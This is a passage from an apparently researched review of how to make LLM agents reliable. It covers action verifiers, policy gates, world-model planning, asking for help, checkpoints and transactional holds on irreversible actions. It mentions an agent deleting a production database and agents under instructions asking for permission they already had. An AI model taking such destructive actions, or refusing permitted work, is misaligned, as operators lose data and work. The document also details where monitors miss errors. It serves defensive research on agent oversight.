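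These checks don't test whether an action is wise. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was valid, and a correctly placed edit that introduces a bug would be valid too. All the errors in the study were artificial, and its only sample from a real model, 42 commands and nine edits by a Claude model, contained no invalid actions. The study therefore doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes or whether the gates would make their runs more consistent.

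### What checks do to whole tasks

Judging whether an action follows company policy usually requires a language model, and the results have been much weaker. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) put a verifier in front of customer-service agents on 165 tasks from τ-bench. They used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each serving as both agent and verifier. In one version, the verifier's instructions repeated the company's rules. When the verifier refused an action, the agent received an explanation and could try again, up to three times per turn. After that, its last proposal went ahead anyway.

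On the retail tasks, the GPT-OSS-20B verifier stopped 94% of the proposals that broke the rules, by the team's count. But the agent completed 21.2% of tasks without a verifier and 21.5% with one, and the share completed without any violation rose only from 0% to 0.6%. The best result was for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, where this share rose from 0.7% to about 5%. Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as runs without one. These figures are averages over three runs, so they don't show how often a task's outcome changed between runs.

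Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations were invented details. For example, when a simulated customer hesitated to identify himself, the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted this. A catch rate of 94% is hard to reconcile with so few clean runs. Most likely, the verifier did not recognise most invented details as violations. Sah and colleagues note that a model reading text cannot easily determine whether an identifier came from the system. They propose a gate that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results, but did not test it.

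The refusals seem to have done little harm. Runs with a refusal but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. The bigger problem was that the agents seldom found a permitted way to finish. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) give this finding their lowest grade of certainty because it rests on one study. They also found that checks during a run give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. An agent can break a rule through several actions that are each harmless on their own.

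*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies office and scientific tasks that recur with small changes. Its system turns an agent's attempt at a task into a program, runs the program, and uses models to find and repair its faults. The finished program calls a model only for things like finding a button. Unlike most work in this field, the study reports how often all of three runs succeed. On 361 desktop tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra, the ordinary agent succeeded in 55.9% of single runs, but in all three runs on only 34.6% of tasks. The programs succeeded in 53.6% of single runs, and in all three runs on 50.4% of tasks.

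That gain came from fixing the procedure in code and required resets. Suh and colleagues restored the computer to its starting state before each trial of the program, so the repeated runs happen in a rehearsal. They designed a verifier to protect the finished program when conditions differ from the rehearsal, and tested the verifier separately. Before each action that changes something, a model receives the task, the screen and the purpose of the action, and outputs "yes" or "no". The action goes ahead unless the probability of "no" reaches a set threshold.

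The verifier was tested by starting correct programs from unexpected states, such as a closed document, which produced 24 actions it should have blocked. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B let 17 of them pass and interrupted at most 8.4% of runs that were going well. Qwen3.8-27B let only 6 pass but interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0% of good runs, depending on the setting. The catch rates are rough because there were only 24 cases, but neither model came close to catching 90% of errors with few false alarms.

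Interruptions also add up over a run. If a run contains ten checked actions, a false-alarm rate of 2.8% per action would interrupt about a quarter of good runs, and a rate of 10% would interrupt about two thirds.

### Matching the check to the stakes

Checking every action equally wastes effort on those that hardly matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, consider agents that rely on facts from earlier sessions. An agent that remembers a customer's address from two months ago can reasonably send printed leaflets there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory's age and source are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot use them alone to decide whether to check it.

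The agent can act, check first, or decline. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date. A check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Declining costs $10 in delay. The chance that the address is out of date falls to 1.2% if the check confirms it and rises to 50% if the check contradicts it. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Send without checking | Check first | Decline |
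|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $10 |
| $200 | $20.00 | $4.80 | $10 |
| $2,000 | $200.00 | $11.00 | $10 |

With these numbers, the cheapest choice is to send when the possible loss is below about $31, check when it is between $31 and $720, and decline when it is higher. If the possible loss is $2,000, for example, even a confirmed address leaves a 1.2% chance of losing it, which is an expected loss of $24. The agent would therefore decline whatever the check found, and the dollar spent on checking would be wasted. In general, a check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agent does. A more reliable check is worth paying for over a wider range of possible losses.

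Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and tested it mainly with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. On ToolSandbox, a set of simulated phone and messaging tasks, they changed the world without the agent's knowledge so that many of its memories were wrong. The gate cut the share of harmful actions from 67% to zero and raised task success from 68% to 74%. It eventually approved an action in only 44% of cases, mostly because so many of the proposals were unsafe. It approved every action that was safe from the start.

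The results were worse on AppWorld, with a simpler version of the gate. Harmful actions fell from 19.0% to 7.9%, but task success also fell, from 35.5% to 28.0%, and the gate held back about 30% of the safe actions. Checking every memory reduced harmful actions to 6.3% but lowered task success to 11.0%. The AppWorld estimates are imprecise because the test had only 100 tasks, each tried with correct memories and with outdated ones. Wang and colleagues repeated the ToolSandbox test with different random results from the checks, but did not report how much the agent's choices vary between runs.

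### Predicting the outcome first

Rules can't cover everything an action might do. An agent can also use a model, called a world model, to predict the result of each possible action, then take the one whose predicted result looks best. This method, called model-based planning, offers some of the benefit of trying several actions without having to undo any.

In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced WebDreamer, a system of this type for agents that use websites. At each step, GPT-4o proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. It then describes how the page would change after each remaining action and rates the predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The system averages several ratings for each action and carries out the one with the highest average.

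| Benchmark | Acting directly | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, copies of websites | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks on real websites | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks on real websites | 20.2% | 25.0% |

These are average success rates for a model that is now old, and the study did not measure consistency. The predictions did contribute to the gain, since most of it disappeared when the model rated the actions without first predicting their results. On VisualWebArena, an agent that actually tried several paths did better than WebDreamer, with a success rate of 26.2%, but took about four times as long. It could try them only because the test let it reset the website and repeat its earlier steps.

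The advantage shrank when Gu and colleagues tried predicting two and three steps ahead. The model tended to invent convenient next actions that were not available on the page it had predicted, so every path began to look promising.

Errors in prediction also accumulate. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training raised the accuracy of an agent's predictions about its environment from 69.9% to 78.3%. If each step of a forecast were right 78.3% of the time, independently of the others, a three-step forecast would be entirely right only 48% of the time. A single good prediction can still save a lot of work. In one case, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject unknown recipients before checking its forwarding rules, so it changed the right setting. Before training, the model predicted the opposite and ran out of time.

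The direction of the errors also matters. Wrongly predicting success is a serious fault in a safety check, whose purpose is to foresee actions that go wrong. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) gives examples in which the model predicted success for commands that did nothing. In one, set in a simulated house, the model predicted that a command to take a certain soap bottle from a bin would result in the agent picking it up, but the command had no effect. Similar commands had succeeded before, and the model missed the detail that made this one fail.

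Other people are harder still to predict. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested predictions in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. Choosing the action with the best predicted result helped when the model had the other players' moves, and it helped more as the number of options grew. Without those moves, the benefit almost vanished. An agent that writes to a customer also has to act without knowing what the other person will do, and its messages are among the hardest actions to take back.

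*Computer-Using World Model* (2026) predicts the next screen in desktop software for each possible action. Agents don't always make good use of such predictions, as *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found, and *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) cites evidence that they struggle to decide when a simulation is worth running. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports that predictions add little when the agent already has a tutorial for the task, perhaps because the tutorial contains much of the same knowledge. Where a copy of the system exists, the agent can avoid prediction errors by trying the action on the copy. Prediction is most useful for systems that nobody can copy, but it is also least reliable for them.

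### Stopping to ask

When neither rules nor predictions settle the matter, the agent can stop and ask. Many benchmarks discourage this because they score only completed tasks. An agent that guesses a missing customer number and happens to be right gets full marks, while one that asks may run out of turns. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that such scoring, together with training on human ratings that favour confident answers, biases agents towards going ahead. They call for informed abstention, a pause that names what is missing and leads to a specific next step. The right step depends on the gap:

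- If the agent lacks information, such as which of two employees called Sarah should get a bonus, it asks for exactly that.
- If it cannot confirm the current state, it makes one limited check, and hands over to a person if that fails.
- If it lacks permission, it describes the exact action and its effects and waits for approval.

They tested this on 144 simulated cases in personnel and server management. In 120 of them something was missing, so the agent should have paused. The other 24 were safe. Each agent ran first without safeguards, then with instructions to pause when necessary, and then with a program outside the agent that checked every tool call. The program used a separate GPT-4o model, which could not see the agent's reasoning, to judge whether the user had given permission. The table gives the share of hazardous cases blocked, followed by the share of safe cases completed.

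| Model | No measures | Instructions | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

When given instructions, GPT-4o and the Claude models asked for permission they already had, while the Gemini models handled the instructions better. With the outside check, all seven models in the study blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous cases and completed 75–92% of safe ones. The evidence is preliminary. With only 24 safe cases, each case changes the completion rate by about four percentage points, and the figures don't show whether an agent would pause at the same point in a second run.

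The outside check is also easier to trust because the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. But the check has to cover every tool, and somebody has to specify which actions need approval. This takes little work for a payroll system with ten operations but a lot for an agent with access to hundreds of services.

### A guarantee for agents that ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies mathematically how often an agent has to ask for help. Most learning algorithms try every kind of action and learn from the results, which is unacceptable if a single mistake can be irreversible. In the paper's model, an agent faces T situations in a row. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. Nobody resets the agent, and it never observes how risky its own actions were.

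Let μ_t be the chance that the action at step t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole sequence is the product of these numbers, and the agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

R = Π μ_t(mentor) − Π μ_t(agent)

A good agent should bring R close to zero, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor should go to zero as T grows.

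They first show that this is impossible in general. For example, situations might lie along a line divided into many short sections, with a coin toss deciding which of two actions is safe in each section. Advice about one section doesn't help with the others. An agent that asks for advice on a shrinking share of steps never gets it for most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but there are so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

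The guarantee needs further assumptions. Advice must carry over between similar situations, so that using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L. The mentor's behaviour must also belong to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that does two things:

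- It keeps a weighted list of rules the mentor might be following, acts on one of them, and asks at random moments to update the weights.
- It also asks whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the questions in unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each remaining mistake. If n numbers describe a situation, regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms.

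Both expressions go in the right direction, but slowly. Over a million steps, the second corresponds to asking on about 10% of steps when n = 1 and about 72% when n = 10. These are upper limits, and an agent might need to ask far less often. But describing a language-model agent's situation could take thousands of numbers, and with n that large, the guarantee hardly differs from asking at every step.

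The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), covers an agent that also has to earn rewards, in an environment where some changes are permanent and no reset is available. The agent and the mentor start from the same state, and their paths may then diverge. The paper proves that the agent's average reward per step can approach the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed that every error was recoverable, that the agent knew a safe policy from the start, or that it would meet only a limited number of different situations.

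Neither paper tests a language model, and some of their assumptions fit language-model agents poorly. The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so the agent will be careless if its mentor is. The most doubtful assumption is the one about similar situations. Requests to delete the test database and the live database may differ by a single word but call for opposite responses. The assumption could still hold if the agent measured similarity by consequences instead of wording, but someone would have to find such a measure. Even if the proof does not apply, an agent should still ask for help in unfamiliar situations, not only when it is unsure.

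### The cost in human time

None of these studies measured how long people spent answering agents' questions, although this may be the largest burden. The verifier in the first example refused 66 proposals in 500 actions. If a person took two minutes to review each refusal, the reviews would take more than two hours, mostly spent approving correct actions. A reviewer who approves 55 harmless actions for every ten real errors may also stop reading carefully and catch a smaller share of the errors.

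Checking only the actions that are hard to undo would take less of a person's time. If 15 of the 500 actions send a message or a payment, the same verifier would refuse about two proposals, and a person would spend four minutes on them. The chance that all 15 actions are right would rise from 74% to 97%. The agent would still make about ten mistakes in the other 485 actions and would need another way to find and undo them.

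## Copies, checkpoints and delayed effects

Checks on the riskiest actions miss many smaller mistakes, such as a wrong edit to a file. These do little harm as long as the operator can still discard them. The agent can therefore work in a copy and hand over only the result. The software around it can save checkpoints and return to one after an error, or hold back messages and payments until the work they depend on has passed a check. These methods make more of the state resettable, so retries and even ensembling can be used on more tasks.

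### Working in a copy

Programmers usually try out a change on a separate copy of the code and merge it into the shared version once it works. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets an agent do the same. When the agent changes or deletes a file, Cordon stores the change in a private layer on top of the real files. The agent sees its own changes, while everyone else still sees the originals. To run a command, Cordon copies the real files, adds the agent's changes and runs the command on the result, so commands start more slowly in a large workspace. At the end, Cordon either applies the changes to the real files or discards them.

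Chen and colleagues tested rollback on five scripted tasks. In each, an agent takes a bad step, the software undoes it, and a test checks whether the work can continue. The experiment used no language model. They compared the software with three ways of undoing changes in Git, a widely used version control system.

| Method | Trials in which work could continue | Leftover file differences (median) | Time to roll back | Time for failed step, rollback and test |
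|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 15 of 15 | 0 | 4 ms | 179 ms |
| Git restore | 0 of 15 | 73 | 11 ms | 100 ms |
| Git reset | 0 of 15 | 73 | 12 ms | 100 ms |
| Git reset, then deleting untracked files | 12 of 15 | 0 | 22 ms | 111 ms |

The first two Git methods affect only files that Git tracks, so they left behind everything else the agent had created. Deleting the untracked files solved most of the problem, but Git did not restore file permissions that the agent had changed. A copy or checkpoint protects only the state it includes, which may be less than a developer assumes. Cordon's whole cycle took longer because it keeps records before anything goes wrong, but the extra 0.08 seconds is small compared with a model call that takes several seconds.

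Keeping failed work out of the main copy can also make an agent more consistent. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that divides its task into units. In each unit, it explores the data, runs code and validates the result. Only validated work enters the agent's workspace and memory. If validation fails, the agent discards the attempt, keeps only the feedback on what went wrong, and tries again, at most twice.

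Part of the validation uses a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which calculates how probable the agent's code is with and without the evidence the agent has collected. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent has to try again. Program errors and criticism from a language model can also cause a retry.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code 64.0%, both with the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. With GLM-5.2 the gap was smaller, 77.4% to 74.2%. Sun and colleagues also measured variation between runs, which is unusual in this field, by running both agents three times on the benchmark's environmental tasks with the Qwen model. The typical spread of a task's score across the three runs was 18.6 percentage points for their agent and 30.9 for Claude Code. The average scores were 88.9% and 63.9%, respectively.

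In terms of variance, that is a fall of about 64%. The average shortfall from a perfect score fell by about 69%, so the method seems to have reduced errors in general and not inconsistent ones in particular. A further comparison on the same tasks bears directly on ensembling:

| Agent | Score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, majority vote of three full runs | 75.2% | 1,121,000 |
| Sun and colleagues' agent, with failed attempts kept | 78.3% | 333,000 |
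| Sun and colleagues' agent, with failed attempts removed | 90.0% | 444,000 |

Discarding bad work during a single run did better than voting over three runs and used 40% as many tokens. The two agents differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of voting. But the last two rows differ only in what happens to failed attempts, and that alone made a difference of 11.7 points. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that a record of past mistakes leads to new ones. It is also consistent with Pakhomov and colleagues' finding that hiding a mistake does harm, because here the mistake is removed from the workspace as well as from the agent's history.

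Merging a copy back is harder if the original has changed in the meantime. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's programs. Several services were running a faulty version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair them, while agent B had to set up a trial copy of one. B looked up the service's version before A repaired it, and A listed the services before B's trial copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy had the faulty version.

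Neither agent had made a mistake, given what it had read. Separate copies would not have helped, because the agents changed different things and a merge would have found no conflict. Whoever merges an agent's work therefore needs to check both whether the changes overlap and whether the facts the agent relied on still hold.

### The arithmetic of checkpoints

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, the agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time, and any error spoils the result. A run then succeeds with probability 0.99^1000. If the operator can judge only the finished work, the agent needs about 23,000 full attempts on average, or 23 million steps.

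Now suppose the software checks the work every ten steps. If the check finds an error, the software goes back to the last checkpoint, and otherwise it saves a new one. Assume for the moment that the check is perfect and that checking and restoring cost nothing. Ten steps in a row are right with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so each block takes 1.106 attempts on average. The whole task takes about 1,106 steps. In general, for N steps with accuracy p and a checkpoint every m steps,

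expected steps = N / p^m

The exponent contains the distance between checkpoints and no longer the length of the task, so the work grows only in proportion to N.

| Steps between checkpoints | Expected steps for the task |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (judged only at the end) | 23 million |
| 100 | 2,732 |
| 10 | 1,106 |
| 1 | 1,010 |

In practice, checks also take work. If each check takes as much work as c steps, the total becomes N(1 + c/m)/p^m. With c = 1, checking after every step doubles the work to about 2,020 steps, and the best interval is about ten steps, for a total of 1,216. With c = 10, the best interval is about 27 steps and the total is about 1,800. Checks that take more work should be further apart, but even then they avoid nearly all the work that would be wasted by checking only at the end.

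Checks that miss errors do more damage than checks that take a lot of resources. If the check finds only 90% of the faulty blocks, about 1% of the blocks that pass are wrong, and only 35% of runs get through all 100 blocks without an error. The check has to find 99% of the faulty blocks for 90% of runs to succeed, and 99.9% for 99% of runs to succeed. The next checkpoint also includes any missed error, so restoring that checkpoint brings the error back. Software that keeps only the latest checkpoint then has no good state to return to.

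Even so, checkpoints with a mediocre check are far better than no checkpoints. If a perfect judge examines the finished work and the agent starts again whenever the work is wrong, the expected total is about 3,100 steps with the 90% check, compared with 23 million without checkpoints.

The calculation also assumes errors are random. A block the agent gets wrong nine times out of ten takes ten attempts on average, but one it always gets wrong never passes.

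Restoring a checkpoint doesn't recall anything the agent has already sent. If one step in each block emails a customer, and the email goes out before the check, the 100 blocks produce about 111 emails, about 11 of them from attempts that the software has discarded.

### Why a restored agent repeats itself differently

An agent restored from a checkpoint can repeat a payment it has already made, which is an example of the output commit problem. Idempotency keys don't prevent the second payment if the restored agent writes a new key for it.

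*ACRFence* measured how often this defeats duplicate detection, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised repeated reference numbers. The bank paid twice in all ten trials in which the software restored a checkpoint saved just before the transfer, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. The trials were few and covered only one model and one kind of task. Turning off random sampling does not reliably prevent double payments, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text that a model produces.

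*ACRFence* proposes a log, kept outside the agent, of every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If only incidental details differ, such as the reference number or the time, the agent receives the recorded answer and the action is not repeated. If the recipient or the amount differs, the software blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Nobody has tested this design, and the second model could misjudge a request. For example, two genuine payments of $500 to the same person look much like one payment and its repeat.

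*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proves that no comparison of this kind can always succeed. Suppose a person approves a payment, and the software then receives the same approval again. The second approval may be an accidental duplicate, which the software should ignore, or a deliberate request to try again on a new branch, which it should carry out. If nothing in the message distinguishes these cases, any fixed rule handles one of them wrongly, and a random choice is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The remedy is to require that each request be labelled as a repeat or a new branch.

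Khan also tested five frameworks for building agents. Most of the tests used ordinary programs instead of language models, so the results show faults in the frameworks and not in a model's choices:

- LangGraph did not repeat completed work when a run paused for approval and then continued. After a crash it did, even though it had saved the result. One test task involved five save operations, and stopping the program after any of the first four led to repeated work.
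- CrewAI repeated a completed step after restoring a checkpoint, although its documentation promises the opposite. The restored state looked right, and only a separate record of outside effects revealed the duplicate. If the step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the agent's own records showed one charge.
- pydantic-graph repeated nothing after a crash in the middle of a step, but only because it could not resume at all.

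In LangGraph, a person could also return to an approval and change the answer, but the change had no effect. The framework acted on the first answer again in all 40 runs with each of two Claude models, so more runs would not produce a better outcome.

LangGraph also duplicated an approved action when several processes sent the same approval at once. With 16 processes, it carried out the action 16 times in each of ten repetitions. Khan wrote an optional addition that marks the approval as used before any action starts. With this addition and two competing processes, the action happened exactly once in each of ten repetitions.

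*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines when an agent can safely return to a checkpoint. In its example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises a payment to supplier R. It then returns to the checkpoint to look at supplier L and merges that branch into the current task. Software that checks only the restored workspace might ask for approval again, or buy from L even though R is about to be paid.

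Their algorithm works from a record of the whole task that the agent cannot alter. It lists every way the task could still finish within the rules, given what has already happened, and removes any that could prevent a result the school still requires. The agent may follow any of the remaining ways, but no others. If none remain, the algorithm rejects the change and gives a proof that no safe way exists.

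The proofs, parts of which the team has checked by computer, also show that the record must link each call to its action, as well as list all calls and approvals. For instance, the software must be able to match a restored request to "approve purchase 42" to the approval the school has already given. Someone therefore has to describe the task's possible calls, their order and its acceptable results in advance. This is realistic for a purchasing process but much less so for an agent that makes up its plan as it goes.

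### Holding effects until the work has been checked

An agent does not need to recall an email it has not yet sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle, which groups several actions into a transaction that should take effect together or not at all. In the paper's example, an agent booking a holiday can cancel the flight for a refund and the hotel for a fee, but it cannot recall the confirmation email once it has been sent.

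1. The agent reserves the flight, the hotel and a car. Atomix lets these calls through immediately and records how to cancel each one. The agent receives the real confirmations.
2. The agent writes the email. Atomix holds it and gives the agent a notice that the message is in a queue.
3. Once every call has returned, the controlling software seals the transaction, and the agent can add nothing more to it.
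4. Atomix waits for any earlier work on the same reservations to finish, then checks that nothing the agent read has changed since. Developers can add a check of the content at this point.
5. If everything is in order, Atomix commits. It sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If something went wrong, for instance because the flight was full, it deletes the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

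The customer never receives a confirmation for a trip that fell through. The hotel still charges its cancellation fee, which Atomix reports to the operator as a remaining loss.

The waiting in step 4 matters when several agents share resources. Atomix numbers transactions in order, and each resource r, such as a hotel reservation, has a frontier F(r). The frontier reaches the number n only when every transaction on r with a number below n has finished. A transaction T with number e(T) may commit only if

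F(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed

If transactions 7 and 8 change the same hotel booking, 8 has to wait for 7, but a transaction on another hotel can go ahead.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the email rule with 500 messages that should not have gone out. In each trial, an event such as a tool failure, a timeout or a veto from a check made the transaction invalid.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
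|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undoing actions afterwards | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and repeating the work | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

All these methods delivered the 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two older techniques also stopped every invalid email, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. If a developer marks an irreversible action as reversible in those 17 lines, Atomix doesn't hold the action, as the row with the wrong classification shows.

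A second test measured recovery from faulty tools. GPT-4.1 worked on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench while the test software made tool calls fail 30% of the time, for example by carrying out a request and then reporting an error. The agent completed 57% of tasks cleanly with Atomix, 53% with checkpoints and repetition, and at most 7% with six other methods. In a larger comparison with fewer faults, which ran 38 tasks three times each, the rates were 59% for Atomix and 54% for checkpoints, a difference that chance could easily explain. Checkpoints were therefore about as good for completing tasks, and the advantage of Atomix is that it can stop unwanted effects before they reach outside systems. These rates are averages, and the paper does not report how much results on individual tasks varied between runs.

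Both tests concern faults that the software could detect. If the agent writes the wrong price in the email and no tool fails, Atomix sends the email unless the developer's own check catches the mistake while the email is held. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together, because it has to release them one after the other. If the second fails permanently, the first has already happened.

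Holding back effects makes a kind of ensembling possible for agents that act on the world. Several branches can attempt the same task, and the software commits the best one and aborts the others. In tests with up to 16 branches, the discarded ones left no lasting effects as long as Atomix held the irreversible actions. Aborting a branch may still cost money. If five branches each reserve a hotel room with a $30 cancellation fee, keeping one booking means paying $120 to cancel the other four.

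Cordon also queues outside actions and checks them together with the file changes at the end of the task. It records where each message's content came from, so a rule can block, for example, a summary based on a file that contains a password. Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each contained a policy violation and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The unprotected agent carried out all 45 violations, and Cordon stopped all 45. The rules covered these kinds of violation, so the result is weak evidence that Cordon would stop ordinary mistakes that no rule describes.

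When the reviewer approved everything, the average workflow took 31.4 seconds with Cordon, including the wait for approval, and 25.6 seconds without it. Cordon made little difference to success on ordinary tasks. The average success rate was 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on part of τ-bench, and 100% both with and without it on part of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Atomix added only microseconds of overhead per call because it does not copy files. In both systems, more of the delay comes from waiting than from this overhead.

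### When the agent needs an answer

When an agent sends a holiday confirmation, a notice that the message is queued is enough, because nothing later depends on a reply. The same notice is useless when the agent is negotiating a price, because the supplier can't answer until the message is sent. Each question therefore forces the software to commit what the agent has done up to that point.

Suppose a task takes an agent an hour of work, and each human review adds a 30-minute wait. If the agent needs no replies from suppliers, one review at the end brings the total to an hour and a half. If it has to ask suppliers five questions one after another, with a review before each, the total including the final review is four hours, plus the time the suppliers take to reply. Sending all five questions together would require only one review before the replies. Early reviewers also have to judge unfinished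 work, so they may miss a mistake that becomes visible only later. By then a supplier has answered a question based on that mistake, and the agent can only send a correction.

Waiting can also make a correct message wrong. An email confirming that an item is in stock may be false two hours later. Atomix guards against this by aborting a transaction if something the agent read has changed, but that works only for information that passes through Atomix.

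Some systems allow neither a copy nor a delay. Lyu and colleagues point out that an engineer repairing a live cluster has to apply a change and see what happens before deciding on the next one. CoAgent therefore lets the agent act on the real system, but through tools with three parts:

- **Prepare** saves whatever the software would need to undo the action.
- **Execute** carries out the action.
- **Reverse** restores the earlier state from what the first part saved.

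For a command that deletes a database, the first part must copy the database's structure and contents before the command runs, because nothing can reconstruct the data afterward. Payments and emails cannot be reversed, so CoAgent holds them until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

CoAgent's main purpose is to stop agents from interfering with each other. In the case of the faulty trial copy, it notified agent B as soon as agent A repaired the original service. B then corrected the version with a single command, 6.4 seconds after A's change. B needed about 29 seconds to redo its work under a method that restarts an agent after a conflict.

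Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of conflicting tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, running each pair ten times under each method. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. With CoAgent, the share of correct trials was about five percentage points lower than when the agents ran one after the other, but the work went 1.4 times as fast and used 15% more tokens. In the five CoAgent trials out of 100 that failed, the agent received CoAgent's notice but wrongly judged that it didn't matter. Restarting agents after conflicts was slower than running them in turn and used 83% more tokens, because each restart discarded minutes of work.

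Lyu and colleagues also gave CoAgent 71 cloud-repair and diagnosis tasks with no ready-made tools. A separate agent, which could read the system but not change it, wrote tools on request. It produced 25, and all 12 that changed anything had a working reverse operation. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, CoAgent solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that typed commands freely. It also took 20% less time and cost 14% less. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to the tools themselves, which served as a list of things worth checking, so the result isn't evidence that undoing actions raises success. Each agent went through the tasks only once, so the experiment didn't measure consistency.

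The reverse part restores only what the first part saved, and it can't undo what customers experienced while the change was live. CoAgent also deletes the saved data when the agent's session commits, so the reverse part can't fix an error that someone discovers the next day. Within those limits, the idea suits accidents like the one at PocketOS. A deletion tool that first copied the volume to a separate place would have made the nine-second command reversible, whatever the agent believed about the volume.

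## Noticing an error after it has happened

An error can be deliberately corrected only after someone or something notices it. For example, a backup of a deleted volume helps only if the mistake is discovered while the backup still exists. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. An agent that succeeded at each of these 70% of the time would fix only about a third of its errors.

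How soon an agent notices an error also matters, because some remedies are available only briefly. If the agent has a chance d of noticing the error at each later step, the chance that it notices within w steps is 1 − (1 − d)^w. With d = 5%, the chance is 64% within 20 steps but only 14% within three. Such an agent would often notice in time to restore last night's backup, but seldom in time to cancel an email that the mail service holds for a few seconds before sending.

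An agent can learn of an error from its own review of its work, from another model's review, or from evidence in the environment, such as a failed test or an account balance that doesn't add up.

### A model reviewing its own answers

Early studies reported large gains from asking a language model to criticise and revise its answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these gains arose because the earlier researchers had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the key, and the table gives the percentage of right answers.

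| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also scored lower after reviewing their answers without the answer key. Debate, in which several copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers, did improve scores, but less than a majority vote did. With nine answers per question, debate scored 83.0% on the mathematics problems and the majority vote scored 88.2%.

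Simple arithmetic shows why review is difficult for a good model. If a model's first answers have accuracy a, and review turns a share u of the wrong answers right and a share v of the right answers wrong, the new accuracy is

a′ = a + (1 − a)u − av

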